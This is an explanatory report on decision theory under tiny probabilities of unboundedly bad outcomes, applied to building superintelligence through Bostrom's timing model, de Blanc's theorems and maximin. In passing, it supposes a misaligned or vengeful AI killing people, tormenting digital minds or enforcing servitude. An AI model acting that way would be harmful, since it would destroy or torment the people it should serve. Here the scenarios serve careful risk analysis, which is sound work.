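# Unboundedly bad outcomes and fanaticism in worst-case reasoning about AI

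## What is an unboundedly bad outcome, and what is fanaticism?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Some of its hardest cases involve a very small probability of a very large harm, and the prospect of advanced artificial intelligence has added new ones. Many philosophers and AI researchers think some future computer programs could be conscious. Such programs, called digital minds, might be able to suffer, and old age or exhaustion would not necessarily end their suffering.

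Suppose that a government can build an AI system that is certain to find a cure for a painful disease, sparing ten million people ten years of suffering each, or 100 million years in total. Building the system also carries a one-in-a-trillion chance of a disaster in which a million digital minds suffer torment for a trillion years. If the government weighs each harm by its probability, the disaster counts as a million years of suffering (a million minds, times a trillion years, times one in a trillion). The cure outweighs it by a hundred to one, so the government should build the system. Most people would probably agree without doing the arithmetic. But the torment in this example could be any length. If it lasted a thousand times longer, the disaster would count as a billion years of suffering and outweigh the cure by ten to one, even though the chance that it never happens would still be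 99.9999999999%.

### Expected value, disvalue and the tail

This is an expected value calculation, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an online introduction to the subject, gives a simpler example in which Charity A saves one person for certain and Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000.

$$\text{Charity A: } 1 \times 1 = 1 \text{ life}$$
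$$\text{Charity B: } 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10 \text{ lives}$$

Charity B has the higher expected value, though it will probably save nobody. Its expected value is still ten lives if the chance shrinks to $10^{-26}$ and the number of people at stake grows to $10^{27}$, but at that point many readers stop trusting expected value as a guide.

The disvalue of an outcome is a number for how bad it is, with larger numbers for worse outcomes. Its disutility is the number that a decision rule uses. The two are the same in a plain expected-value calculation, but several proposals try to escape the puzzle by letting them differ. The tail of a probability distribution is its extreme and improbable end. In the government's case, the tail consists of the trillion-year torment and anything worse.

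### Worse than extinction

Discussions of catastrophic risk often treat human extinction as the worst thing that could happen. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor object that this definition lumps extinction together with futures full of suffering. They propose a separate category, the suffering risk or s-risk, which is roughly the risk of a future with suffering on a vastly larger scale than has occurred so far. (Their stricter definition compares the suffering with the future suffering that present action could be expected to affect.) The category depends on the amount of suffering, regardless of how much happiness exists beside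 it. An event that adds $10^{25}$ unhappy beings to a future with $10^{35}$ happy ones is an s-risk on their account, but not an existential risk.

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts the possible causes of such a future by whether anyone intends the harm. Suffering might be a by-product, for instance if an interstellar civilization ran large computations on minds that happened to suffer. A cruel ruler or a vengeful AI might inflict it on purpose. It might also go on without anyone acting, as the suffering of wild animals does now.

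There is a short argument for ranking some of these futures below extinction. Extinction ends lives and prevents everything good that would have followed, which is an enormous loss to anyone who counts missing happiness as a loss. But nobody suffers in an empty world. If the population that would have lived happily lived in torment instead, the same happiness would be lost and there would be suffering as well. So even a person who thinks extinction astronomically bad has reason to call this outcome worse, and a person who cares mostly about suffering will call it much worse. This ranking leaves out how likely each outcome is. To DiGiovanni, the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, which is one reason why people who hope for a long and happy future may still give priority to preventing extinction.

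### How an outcome can keep getting worse

A future of this kind gets worse if the suffering lasts longer, if more minds suffer, or if each mind suffers more intensely. Physics or biology might set upper limits on all three.

The best-known limit on how long a bad outcome could last comes from the accelerating expansion of the universe. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman estimate that a civilization could only ever gather about $3.5 \times 10^{67}$ joules of energy, because the expansion eventually carries distant matter out of reach. An accelerating universe also has a faint temperature of its own, and keeping a computer colder than this takes energy, so there is a minimum energy needed to process each bit of information. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives about $1.35 \times 10^{120}$ bits for the entire future. If consciousness is a form of computation,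 then any civilization has a finite total lifetime, and so would any torment.

This result depends on dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration, staying constant, which is now in some doubt. According to *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), astronomers have used two large sky surveys to claim that dark energy changes over time, at a significance of 4.2 sigma, short of the five sigma physicists usually require for a discovery. According to *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026), the universe would last forever if dark energy regained its strength or faded almost to nothing while remaining positive, but would collapse after a finite time if dark energy turned negative. Krauss and Starkman derived their ceiling for a universe that is itself endless, so an endless universe would not by itself permit endless torment. But if dark energy fades, their derivation no longer applies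 as it stands.

Subjective time may be a better measure than calendar time. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that subjective time is what matters for well-being. They expect that, given enough hardware, digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions. At a million times human speed, a trillion years of experience would fit into a million calendar years.

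Increasing the number of minds is easier than extending their lives. Anyone with the hardware can copy a program exactly and quickly, so a population of digital minds could grow exponentially until it ran short of materials or energy. The limit on computation discussed above still applies, because more minds and longer lives both use the same supply.

Intensity is the least clear of these dimensions. Human pain has a biological range, because evolution would tend to fix the strength of pains and pleasures at whatever level produced roughly the right effort to avoid or obtain things. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an engineered mind need not be limited to that range, and that misery outside all human experience might be possible. They also consider a possible maximum, a state that captures all of a mind's attention and overrides every other concern, but reply that a larger mind might contain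 a greater amount of such a state. If they are right, intensity too is limited only by the resources that go into the mind. This is speculative, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how much worse one pain is than another. The argument about unbounded badness doesn't need intensity, since duration and numbers are enough.

A physical ceiling does little to resolve the puzzle. Suppose, for illustration, that a mind needs $10^{15}$ bits a second. The budget of $1.35 \times 10^{120}$ bits then has room for about $4 \times 10^{97}$ years of experience, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of filling all of it with torment comes to $4 \times 10^{85}$ expected years, compared with $10^{8}$ for the cure. The decision-maker also cannot be certain that the ceiling is real. According to the essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the stakes would grow further in the unlikely event that physics allows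 the creation of new "baby universes". Anyone who gives such ideas a non-zero probability has to consider an open-ended list of outcomes, even if the actual world is finite.

### Unboundedly bad and infinitely bad

A class of outcomes is unboundedly bad if every outcome in it is finitely bad but, for each one, there is another that is much worse. Similarly, every whole number is finite, but there is no largest one. Torment for $T$ years, where $T$ can be any finite number, is such a class, provided that the badness grows without limit as $T$ increases. "Infinitely bad" instead describes a single outcome whose badness exceeds every finite amount. The obvious candidate is torment that never ends.

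The two behave differently in a calculation. Any non-zero probability of an infinitely bad outcome gives an option infinite expected disvalue. A one-in-a-trillion chance of it and a 90% chance of it come out the same, and expected value can no longer tell the options apart. With finite outcomes the probabilities keep their meaning, and one has to ask how large $T$ must be before a given probability of it matters. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, draws the line in the same place, between wagers with very large finite stakes and "properly Pascalian" ones, after Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God because the reward would be infinite. (Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens some vast harm unless the victim hands over a little money, usually has finite stakes.)

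However, outcomes that are all finite can still raise the problems of infinity, because their expected total can be infinite. Suppose that a torment lasts two years with probability 1/2, four years with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on. Every possible length is finite, but each adds exactly one year to the expected total, and there are infinitely many possibilities, so the total is infinite. This happens only if the probabilities fall slowly enough as the lengths grow. If they fell by a factor of four each time the length doubled, the expected total would be finite.

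### Negative fanaticism

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell states fanaticism in a positive and a negative form. Positive fanaticism is the view that for any finite good $x$ and any probability $p$ above zero, some finite good $y$ is so great that a chance $p$ of getting $y$ is better than having $x$ for certain. Negative fanaticism is the view that for any finite loss $x$ and any probability $p$ above zero, some finite loss $y$ is so bad that suffering $x$ for certain is better than facing $y$ with probability $p$.

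Negative fanaticism is the thesis that for any certain loss and any probability, however small, there is some possible loss large enough to make the gamble worse than the certain loss. It does not settle whether any particular gamble is worse. Someone who would build the system in the government's case thinks that the risk of a trillion years of torment does not justify going without the cure, but they have not yet rejected negative fanaticism. To reject it, they would have to hold that for some certain loss and some probability, no finite torment is enough to justify accepting that certain loss, however long the torment lasts and however many minds it affects.

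Fanaticism in this sense has little to do with zeal. Katsafanas (2019), in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, finds that Enlightenment philosophers such as Locke and Kant broadly agreed that a fanatic has an unwavering commitment to an ideal, will not submit it to rational criticism, and claims some non-rational authority for it. He thinks this definition is too thin and adds, among other things, a need to treat certain values as sacred and an identity bound up with a group. On his description, the zealot will sacrifice anything for the ideal and pays little attention to the odds of achieving it. A person who accepts negative fanaticism may instead be calm and open to correction, and may reach an extreme choice by paying close attention to the odds. The thesis can also interest people who do not hold it, such as Russell, who writes that he does not know whether fanaticism is true.

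Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same property recklessness, because "fanaticism" has been used for several different things, including an obsession with infinite payoffs. Their term suits the positive form, since trading a certain good for a wild gamble is reckless in the everyday sense. It is awkward for the negative form, where the "reckless" person accepts a terrible certain loss to avoid a minute risk. The rest of this report uses the term "negative fanaticism" for the negative form.

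### A claim about value and a claim about decision

Russell finds two ideas inside the thesis. One is about value: some outcomes are extremely bad, and there is no limit to how bad they get. The other is about decision: a tiny chance of something bad enough can outweigh a certain and weighty loss. Under expected value the decision idea is already in place, so everything rests on the claim about value. Beckstead and Thomas give the proof for gains, and it carries over to losses. Write $D(x)$ for the disvalue of a loss $x$. If badness has no limit, then for any $x$ and $p$ there is a finite loss $y$ with

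$$D(y) > \frac{D(x)}{p}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad p \cdot D(y) > D(x).$$

The risk is then worse than the certain loss, which is negative fanaticism. In the government's case, $D(x)$ is $10^{8}$ years of suffering and $p$ is $10^{-12}$, so the risk is worse once the possible loss exceeds $10^{20}$ years, equivalent to a million minds each suffering for a hundred trillion years. If instead no loss has a disvalue above some limit $B$, then for any probability $p$ smaller than $D(x)/B$, the product $p \cdot D(y)$ is less than $D(x)$ for every loss $y$. So under expected value, negative fanaticism holds exactly when badness is unbounded.

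A critic can therefore reject either claim. Rejecting the claim about value means holding that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. Russell's example is exponential discounting, which economists often apply to the future. If each year of torment counts for 1% less than the year before, even endless torment adds up to no more than a hundred years at full weight. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that such a limit is credible for suffering. They write that additional years of bad life "do not seem to diminish in their badness", and they are more sceptical of a limit on badness than on goodness.

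Someone who denies the claim about decision accepts that the longer torment is worse in proportion to its length, but does not give it proportionally more weight when choosing. They might use a bounded disutility function, whose values approach a finite limit as outcomes get worse, while accepting that the outcomes keep getting worse. Or they might treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, also departs from expected value, but it does so by ignoring probabilities.

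Russell calls it natural, though not logically inevitable, to accept both forms of fanaticism. DiGiovanni describes a common view on which adding a miserable life to a miserable population is just as bad however many such lives there are already, while each extra happy life adds less good than the last. If the added good shrinks fast enough for total goodness to have a limit, someone who holds this view and follows expected value will accept negative fanaticism and reject positive fanaticism.

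We can't always tell which of the two claims a critic is denying. Telling them apart requires a scale of how bad things are that doesn't already depend on how people weigh risks, and some philosophers doubt that there is one. Beckstead and Thomas mention John Broome, who thinks the question "how much better?" is at best ambiguous. On this approach, expected value theory gives the question its meaning, so a person who would build the system no matter how long the torment might last has already put a limit on its badness, however bad they feel the trillionth year would be.

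## Can a tiny chance of endless torment decide whether to build AI?

The example of the government with the cure used invented numbers for both options. A published model of the larger choice, whether to build very advanced AI at all, has better-grounded numbers, though it leaves out torment. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how soon people alive today should want superintelligence, which here means AI far more capable than any human. He deliberately gives no precise definition. In his simplest version, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never.

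### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Some opponents of advanced AI compare building it to playing Russian roulette with the whole species, but Bostrom compares it to a risky operation for severe heart disease. The patient may die in surgery, but without it the disease will kill them. He thinks everyone alive is in roughly this position, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest will die within decades.

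The model needs only a few numbers. Bostrom supposes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left. (Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference.) With superintelligence, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, or one in 1,400, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching also carries a risk $x$ of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

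$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40, \qquad \text{that is, when } x < 97.1\%.$$

Even at a 50% risk of universal death, the average comes to 700 years, more than 17 times what people have now.

The threshold depends heavily on how much life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, the highest risk worth taking would drop to 33%. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) gives Bostrom's estimate as 1,200 to 1,400 years and describes it as theoretical. Bostrom told readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that launching can raise life expectancy even when the risk is quite high. He also said it would be highly misleading to read the model as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable.

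In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety research reduces the risk while people wait, later years count for less, and extra years add less value to an already long life. Many of these models favour a pause of months or a few years once the technology exists. He writes that the analysis alone does not imply support for any particular policy.

### What the model leaves out

Bostrom subtitled the paper "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", and both parts of the subtitle limit its scope. Because the paper counts only existing people and not later generations, the loss from extinction is the remaining 40 years of each of about eight billion people.

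This omission has drawn most of the criticism. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom adds that the model measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want, which includes a future for humanity. He thinks most people would refuse to trade even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a thousand-year life. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched. One forum reader recalculated the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moves from eight months away to eleven years away. Bostrom replies that the existing-people view isn't his final position, but that it may be one component of a more plausible one.

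The restriction to "mundane" considerations matters more for the question of torment. Bostrom calls a consideration mundane if most educated people would not find it outlandish. He sets the rest aside as "arcane", including infinite ethics (the study of how to compare outcomes of infinite value) and digital minds with moral status. He thinks these topics are important, but says that bringing them in at the start would obscure simpler points. He writes in a footnote that, outside the mundane, expected remaining lifespan might be infinite with or without superintelligence, and then the inequality above could not compare the two options.

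In the comments on the forum version, a reader objects that the model covers only ordinary life, long life and universal death, though AI could do worse than kill everyone. Powerful people who aligned AI to themselves could use it to hold everyone else in inescapable servitude, which the reader considers a typical result of nearly getting alignment right. Another reader replies that Bostrom left out suffering risks on purpose, counting them as arcane. A third disagrees, writing, "Fates worse than death are hardly arcane." This reader says they happen every day, and that medicine able to cure every disease and stop ageing would also make it possible to inflict far worse fates.

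The third reader has a point about consistency, since a model in which medicine extends life to 1,400 years already assumes most of the technology needed to keep someone captive that long. Still, the second reader describes the paper correctly, and a simple model can leave out a possibility without denying it. Bostrom does consider that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive. In his conclusions he counts this as a reason to tolerate an even higher risk of misalignment, because fewer people would die. That inference holds only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

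### The launch example

The launch example adds torment to the model. This extension is the report's own, and Bostrom's paper contains no such calculation. Let $h$ be the chance that launching leads to the torment outcome, in which the people now alive suffer for $T$ years each. Let $w$ be how bad a year of torment is compared with how good a good year is, so that $w = 1$ means one year of torment exactly cancels one good year. Someone who maximizes expected value should then launch if

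$$(1 - x - h) \times 1{,}400 \;-\; h \times w \times T \;>\; 40.$$

If the risk of death is 10% and $w = 1$, launching without torment gives 1,260 expected years, 1,220 more than never launching. The possibility of torment cancels this gain when $h \times T$ reaches about 1,220 years. Launching therefore becomes the worse option once $T$ passes about 1.22 billion years if $h$ is one in a million, or about 1.22 quadrillion years if $h$ is one in a trillion.

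Most people would put $w$ well above 1. If one year of torment outweighs a thousand good years, the one-in-a-million risk becomes decisive at 1.22 million years, not 1.22 billion. The extinction risk $x$, which people usually argue about, matters less than $h$. Raising $x$ from 10% to 90% cuts the critical length by a factor of twelve, from 1.22 billion years to about 100 million, whereas lowering $h$ from one in a million to one in a trillion multiplies it by a million.

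Launching is the worse choice whenever $T$ exceeds $1{,}360 / (h \times w)$, even with no risk of death. So if $T$ has no limit, a large enough $T$ makes launching worse for any positive $h$, however small. Refusing to launch for this reason is negative fanaticism, because it forgoes centuries of life for certain to avoid a tiny chance of torment.

Expected value also does not depend on how the risk is spread between people. Bostrom notes that $x$ can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, and $h$ can likewise stand for the expected fraction that suffers. A one-in-a-million chance that everyone suffers for $T$ years then counts the same as a certainty that about 8,000 people do. Many people would react very differently to these two cases. The servitude that worried the forum reader is closer to the second, since a ruler with absolute power may want only some victims.

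The example caps the good outcome at 1,400 years but puts no cap on the bad one. Bostrom calls 1,400 a conservative figure, since people who could upload their minds to computers and keep backup copies might live vastly longer. If a successful launch gave people a billion years each, a one-in-a-million torment would have to last about 900 trillion years to outweigh it. If neither outcome has a limit, a long enough paradise would be decisive by the same reasoning as a long enough torment.

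Discounting the future, which Russell gives as an example of a limit on badness, would solve the problem, and Bostrom discounts in his later models. At his middle rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years at full weight, and one of 40 years counts as about 18. Endless torment also counts as only 33 years. With $x$ at 10% and $w$ at 1, launching would still be better unless the chance of endless torment exceeded about 17%. The drawback is that a year of torment a century from now counts as about a twentieth as bad as a year of torment today.

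### Counting in bands

It is somewhat unfair to hold $h$ at one in a million while making $T$ as large as one likes. A torment of a trillion years is surely less likely than one of a thousand years, if only because whatever keeps it going would have to last longer. A fairer calculation gives each length its own probability and adds up the results.

Suppose possible torments fall into bands, each ten times as long as the one before. The first band represents torments of 1,000 years and has a one-in-a-million chance, so it adds a thousandth of a year to the expected torment per person. What each later band adds depends on how fast the chances fall. Since each band is ten times as long as the last, it adds twice as much if it is a fifth as likely, and half as much if it is a twentieth as likely. The table shows the expected years of torment that some of the bands add, and the running totals.

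| Band | Length of torment (years) | Added, if each band is a fifth as likely | Running total | Added, if each band is a twentieth as likely | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.00025 | 0.00175 |
| 11 | $10^{13}$ | 1.02 | 2.05 | 0.000001 | 0.002 |
| 20 | $10^{22}$ | 524 | 1,049 | about $10^{-9}$ | 0.002 |
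| 21 | $10^{23}$ | 1,049 | 2,097 | about $10^{-9}$ | 0.002 |

Expected torment must exceed about 1,220 years per person to outweigh the advantage of launching. If the chances fall to a twentieth with each band, the infinite series adds up to only 0.002 years per person, or about 17 hours, so the torment would not change the decision of anyone who accepts those chances. If the chances fall to a fifth with each band, the sum diverges, growing without limit as one adds bands. Someone who counts twenty bands finds 1,049 years of expected torment and launches, but including the twenty-first, which has a probability of about one in $10^{20}$, raises the total to 2,097 years and leads them to refuse.

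A smaller starting probability doesn't help much in the diverging case. If the first band had a chance of one in a million trillion, the reversal would come 40 bands later. Physical limits don't help much either. The earlier estimate of the universe's capacity for computation leaves room for around $5 \times 10^{87}$ years of experience for each of eight billion people, which ends the count at about the 85th band. The sum is then finite, but it is still about $4 \times 10^{22}$ years.

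The dividing line is a tenth. Whenever each tenfold increase in badness is less than a tenth as likely as the last, the bands shrink and the sum settles. At exactly a tenth they all add the same amount, as in the earlier case of a torment that might double in length again and again, and the total still grows without limit. (It would grow very slowly here. More than a million bands would have to go by before launching lost its advantage.)

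So the decision depends on whether each band far out in the tail is a fifth or a twentieth as likely as the one before, and nobody can measure that ratio. In the second band, the two assumptions give chances of one in 5 million and one in 20 million. No record of past events could show which is right for something that has never happened, and by the 21st band the two chances differ by a factor of about a trillion. Anyone doing the sum has to guess the ratio from general views about how extreme events are distributed, or stop at an arbitrary band.

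### De Blanc's theorem

Two papers by the mathematician Peter de Blanc show that, under one influential way of assigning probabilities, the chances of ever-worse outcomes cannot fall quickly enough to settle the matter.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) concerns an agent that doesn't know what rule its environment follows. The agent gives some positive probability to every rule that a computer program could carry out and that fits what it has seen so far. One well-known way to do this, algorithmic probability, gives more weight to rules that a shorter program can express. It is appealing because it rules out none of these rules in advance, and theorists use it to define idealized AI systems. The best known is AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power. De Blanc proves that if the agent he considers has a utility function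 that a computer could calculate, its expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

The proof depends on how large a number a short program can produce. Put all possible programs in a numbered list, and let $B(n)$ be the largest output of any of the first $n$ programs, ignoring those that run forever. $B(n)$ grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of $n$. (If some computable function stayed ahead of $B(n)$ from some point on, one could write a program whose output exceeded the function's value at the program's own place in the list, which is a contradiction.) De Blanc also assumes that the agent's probabilities never fall below some positive, computable floor, though this floor can sink quickly.

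Since utility has no bound, each of these enormous outputs can be turned into a hypothesis that fits the agent's observations and has at least that much utility. Utility along this sequence therefore grows like $B(n)$, while the probabilities shrink no faster than a computable function. For infinitely many hypotheses, the utility is greater than one divided by the probability. The expected-utility series therefore has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more and cannot converge.

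Such an agent therefore cannot make the reassuring assumption about the bands in the launch example. By the one-twentieth rule, a torment of $10^{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ years lies about ten billion bands down and has a probability of roughly one in $20^{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. But a program of only a few dozen characters can print that number of years, so a hypothesis containing it is short and has a vastly higher probability under algorithmic probability.

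*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If utility has no lower limit, the expected utility of every policy, including doing nothing, is either undefined or minus infinity. If utility has no limit in either direction, expected utility is always undefined. In the launch example as it stands, a diverging tail would imply never launching, but expected utility gives de Blanc's agent no way to choose.

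The expected difference in utility between launching and not launching also fails to converge. The worlds that de Blanc constructs deliver their huge utilities whatever the agent does, so those utilities might cancel out in the comparison. But an agent that considers every program must also consider some in which enormous torment follows only if it launches, and others in which the torment follows only if it doesn't.

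The theorem's four main assumptions are that every computable environment gets a positive probability, that these probabilities have a computable lower bound, that utility is unbounded in a way a computer could detect, and that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc thinks the last may be the most questionable philosophically, and compares it to a person who cares only about their perceptions of family and friends and not about the people themselves. The proof therefore doesn't cover a decision-maker who worries about the torment of strangers they will never see, though de Blanc suspects the argument may extend to some other kinds of utility function.

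Dropping any of the assumptions avoids the problem. The agent could refuse to consider some computable environments, but it would need a principled reason for excluding the ones that cause trouble. It could also have a utility function that no computer can calculate. De Blanc gives an example in which the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Utility is then unbounded and every expected utility is still finite, but nobody values outcomes that way. He says the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function.

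More recent theoretical work on AI uses similar conditions. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that even when almost all of a population of AI programs ends up at one level of fitness, a small chance of a single catastrophic program can still send expected utility to minus infinity. Expected utility converges if the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes AIXI to a wide range of utility functions and finds that some of them leave the agent with no best policy. In one case, the agent should eventually take a particular action, but it always does better by waiting one more step. The paper excludes such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough initial part of a history determines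 its utility to within any chosen margin.

### Where the probability comes from

None of this gives a reason to think that $h$ is above zero. The example assumes a value for $h$, and de Blanc's agent gives every computable world a positive probability because its rules for forming beliefs require it. Those rules provide no evidence about what superintelligence would do.

Participants in the forum discussion do offer reasons, of varying strength. Those who expect servitude point out that powerful people have often wanted to feel dominant, and that some of them would be sadistic. A reader who disagrees replies that the economic motive for servitude disappears once machines do everything better than humans, and doubts that the rich are mostly cruel rather than mostly selfish. These arguments are about whether the powerful would mistreat people at all. Even if the pessimists are convincing on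 that point, they have given no number for $h$, and expecting a billion years of torment rather than decades of mistreatment requires a further explanation of what would keep the torturers, or the machines, going for so long.

The example also assigns a chance of torment only to launching. Never launching gives 40 years for certain, because neither Bostrom's simple model nor the extension includes an outcome worse than death in that case. A world that pauses AI might carry some risk of torment too, and anyone who accepts a positive $h$ for launching merely because they can't rule torment out would have to do the same for pausing.

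## Does maximin avoid fanaticism?

The sums above depend on a probability that nobody can measure, so one might want to choose without probabilities. The best-known rule for doing this is maximin, which means picking the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

The table applies maximin to the launch example. The values are years of life per person, and a year of torment counts as minus one. For now the torment lasts 1,000 years. It also includes a third option, a limited AI system that would extend life to only 300 years but could never keep anyone in torment for more than ten years.

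| Option | If it goes well | If AI kills everyone | If torment follows | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Launch the limited system | 300 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Launch superintelligence | 1,400 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Maximin favours never launching, because its worst outcome, 40, is the best of the three. If that option were unavailable, maximin would favour the limited system. Because maximin ignores probabilities, this would hold even if the limited system carried a one-in-ten chance of torment and superintelligence a one-in-a-trillion chance.

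Even without the torment column, maximin also rejects launching superintelligence, because the worst outcome of launching is then immediate death, which scores 0, compared with 40 for not launching. Under maximin, any risk of death above zero is too high, whereas in Bostrom's calculation launching is better at any risk below 97.1%.

### Why people turn to maximin for AI

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can work out the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Economists now call the second Knightian uncertainty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has recently defended a limited use of maximin, thinks AI may be a case of it. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Maximin is attractive in such cases because it needs no probabilities.

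Some of the possible losses are also irreversible. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a coin flip that pays ten dollars or nothing with a guaranteed four dollars. Reasonable people might disagree about which to take once, but over a long series nearly everyone would take the flip, which averages five dollars. Nobody can launch superintelligence many times and average the outcomes. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, gives the maxim behind rules like maximin as "Live to fight another day", which would be impossible after extinction or permanent captivity.

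### When there is no worst outcome

Now suppose the torment lasts $T$ years, where $T$ can be any finite number. Launching then has no worst outcome. Maximin compares options by their worst outcomes, so strictly speaking it cannot rank launching against anything.

One repair is to give an option a score of minus infinity if its outcomes get worse without limit. Never launching then wins again, with a score of 40 against minus infinity. But this works only if never launching is perfectly safe. Someone who cannot rule out unlimited torment under either option must give both, and every other option they can think of, a score of minus infinity, so all of them tie. De Blanc's agent, which gives every computable world some probability, would face this tie in every decision. The usual tie-breaker compares the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, but this fails when there is no worst outcome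 to start from.

Expected value does better here in at least some cases. In the one-twentieth case, it gives a clear answer because the sum converges even though the torments have no upper limit. Under maximin, the low probability of the longer torments makes no difference.

### When there is a worst outcome

Suppose instead that there is a limit to how bad outcomes can be, so that maximin always gives a ranking. In a mild case, the worst possible result of launching is a painless death for everyone, with a probability of one in a trillion. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 0.008. If they refuse to launch, each of them loses 1,360 years of life, or about 11 trillion years in total. Under maximin they should still refuse.

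Maximin is fanatical even when the stakes are not enormous. It requires accepting a certain loss to avoid any risk, however improbable, of a slightly worse one. Limiting how bad outcomes can be ends negative fanaticism under expected value, but it makes almost no difference under maximin. Maximin would still require accepting any certain loss less bad than the limit to avoid a tiny risk of a worse one.

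Maximin can also give no reason to make a disaster less likely. In Buchak's illustrative figures for climate policy, an "industrious" policy has a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people, and a "precautionary" policy cuts the chance to 1%. Both have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equal. In the launch example, research that lowered the chance of torment from one in ten to one in a trillion would not make launching any better under maximin, but a safeguard that shortened the longest possible torment by a day would.

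### The formal result

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. They study how an agent who is uncertain between moral theories should combine the theories' ratings of the available actions. The agent has some credence in each theory, meaning a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The mathematics also applies to ordinary uncertainty if one reads "theory" as "possible state of the world" and "credence" as "probability".

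In one example, a firefighting robot must choose between a room where one person is certainly in danger and a room where there is a 50% chance that four people are. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, under which the uncertain room scores −1 and the certain room −2. It has a credence of 0.01 in a theory of absolute duties, under which the uncertain room scores −10,000 and the certain room −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are −100.99 for the uncertain room and −11.98 for the certain room, so the robot goes to the certain room because of a theory it considers very unlikely. Maximin also selects the certain room, because its worst score is −1,000 and the uncertain room's is −10,000.

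Szabo and colleagues then define degrees of fanaticism. A method is $k$-fanatical if, for any set of theories and any set of actions, new theories with a total credence of at most $k$ can be added so that the final ranking matches the one the new theories give on their own and differs from the one the old theories give. A method is "Pascalian" if it is $k$-fanatical for every $k$ between 0 and 0.5.

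| Method | How it scores an action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Credence-weighted average of all ratings | Pascalian |
| Maximin | Lowest rating | Pascalian |
| $k$-trimmed mean | Average after dropping extreme ratings, up to a credence of $k$ at each end | Fanatical only for credences above $k$ |
| Median | Middle rating, weighted by credence | Not fanatical at any level |

The proofs show how differently the two Pascalian methods fail. To dominate an average, the new theory must multiply its ratings by one over its credence, so that a theory with a credence of one in a million needs ratings a million times larger. To dominate maximin, the new theory only has to rate every action a point or two below the lowest existing rating and put the current favourite at the bottom. Its credence doesn't appear in the calculation at all. (The printed proof mislabels the lowest-rated action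 as the favourite, but the argument works once this is put right.)

The median avoids fanaticism because it doesn't depend on how extreme the best and worst outcomes are. In the launch example, the median result of launching is 1,400 years as long as death and torment together have a probability below one half. Even a 49% chance of torment for a trillion years would make no difference. Szabo and colleagues accept that this may be a serious drawback and lean towards moderate trimming, which means choosing a probability below which even the worst possibilities do not count.

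### Gardiner's conditions

Most defenders of maximin would say that these examples misuse it. John Rawls, who made the rule famous in his theory of justice, called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned those circumstances into a test for environmental policy in 2006. Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle (roughly, that a lack of certainty about a serious harm is no excuse for failing to prevent it) uses maximin only if four things are true:

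- There are no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-maker cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes that the decision-maker could hardly accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

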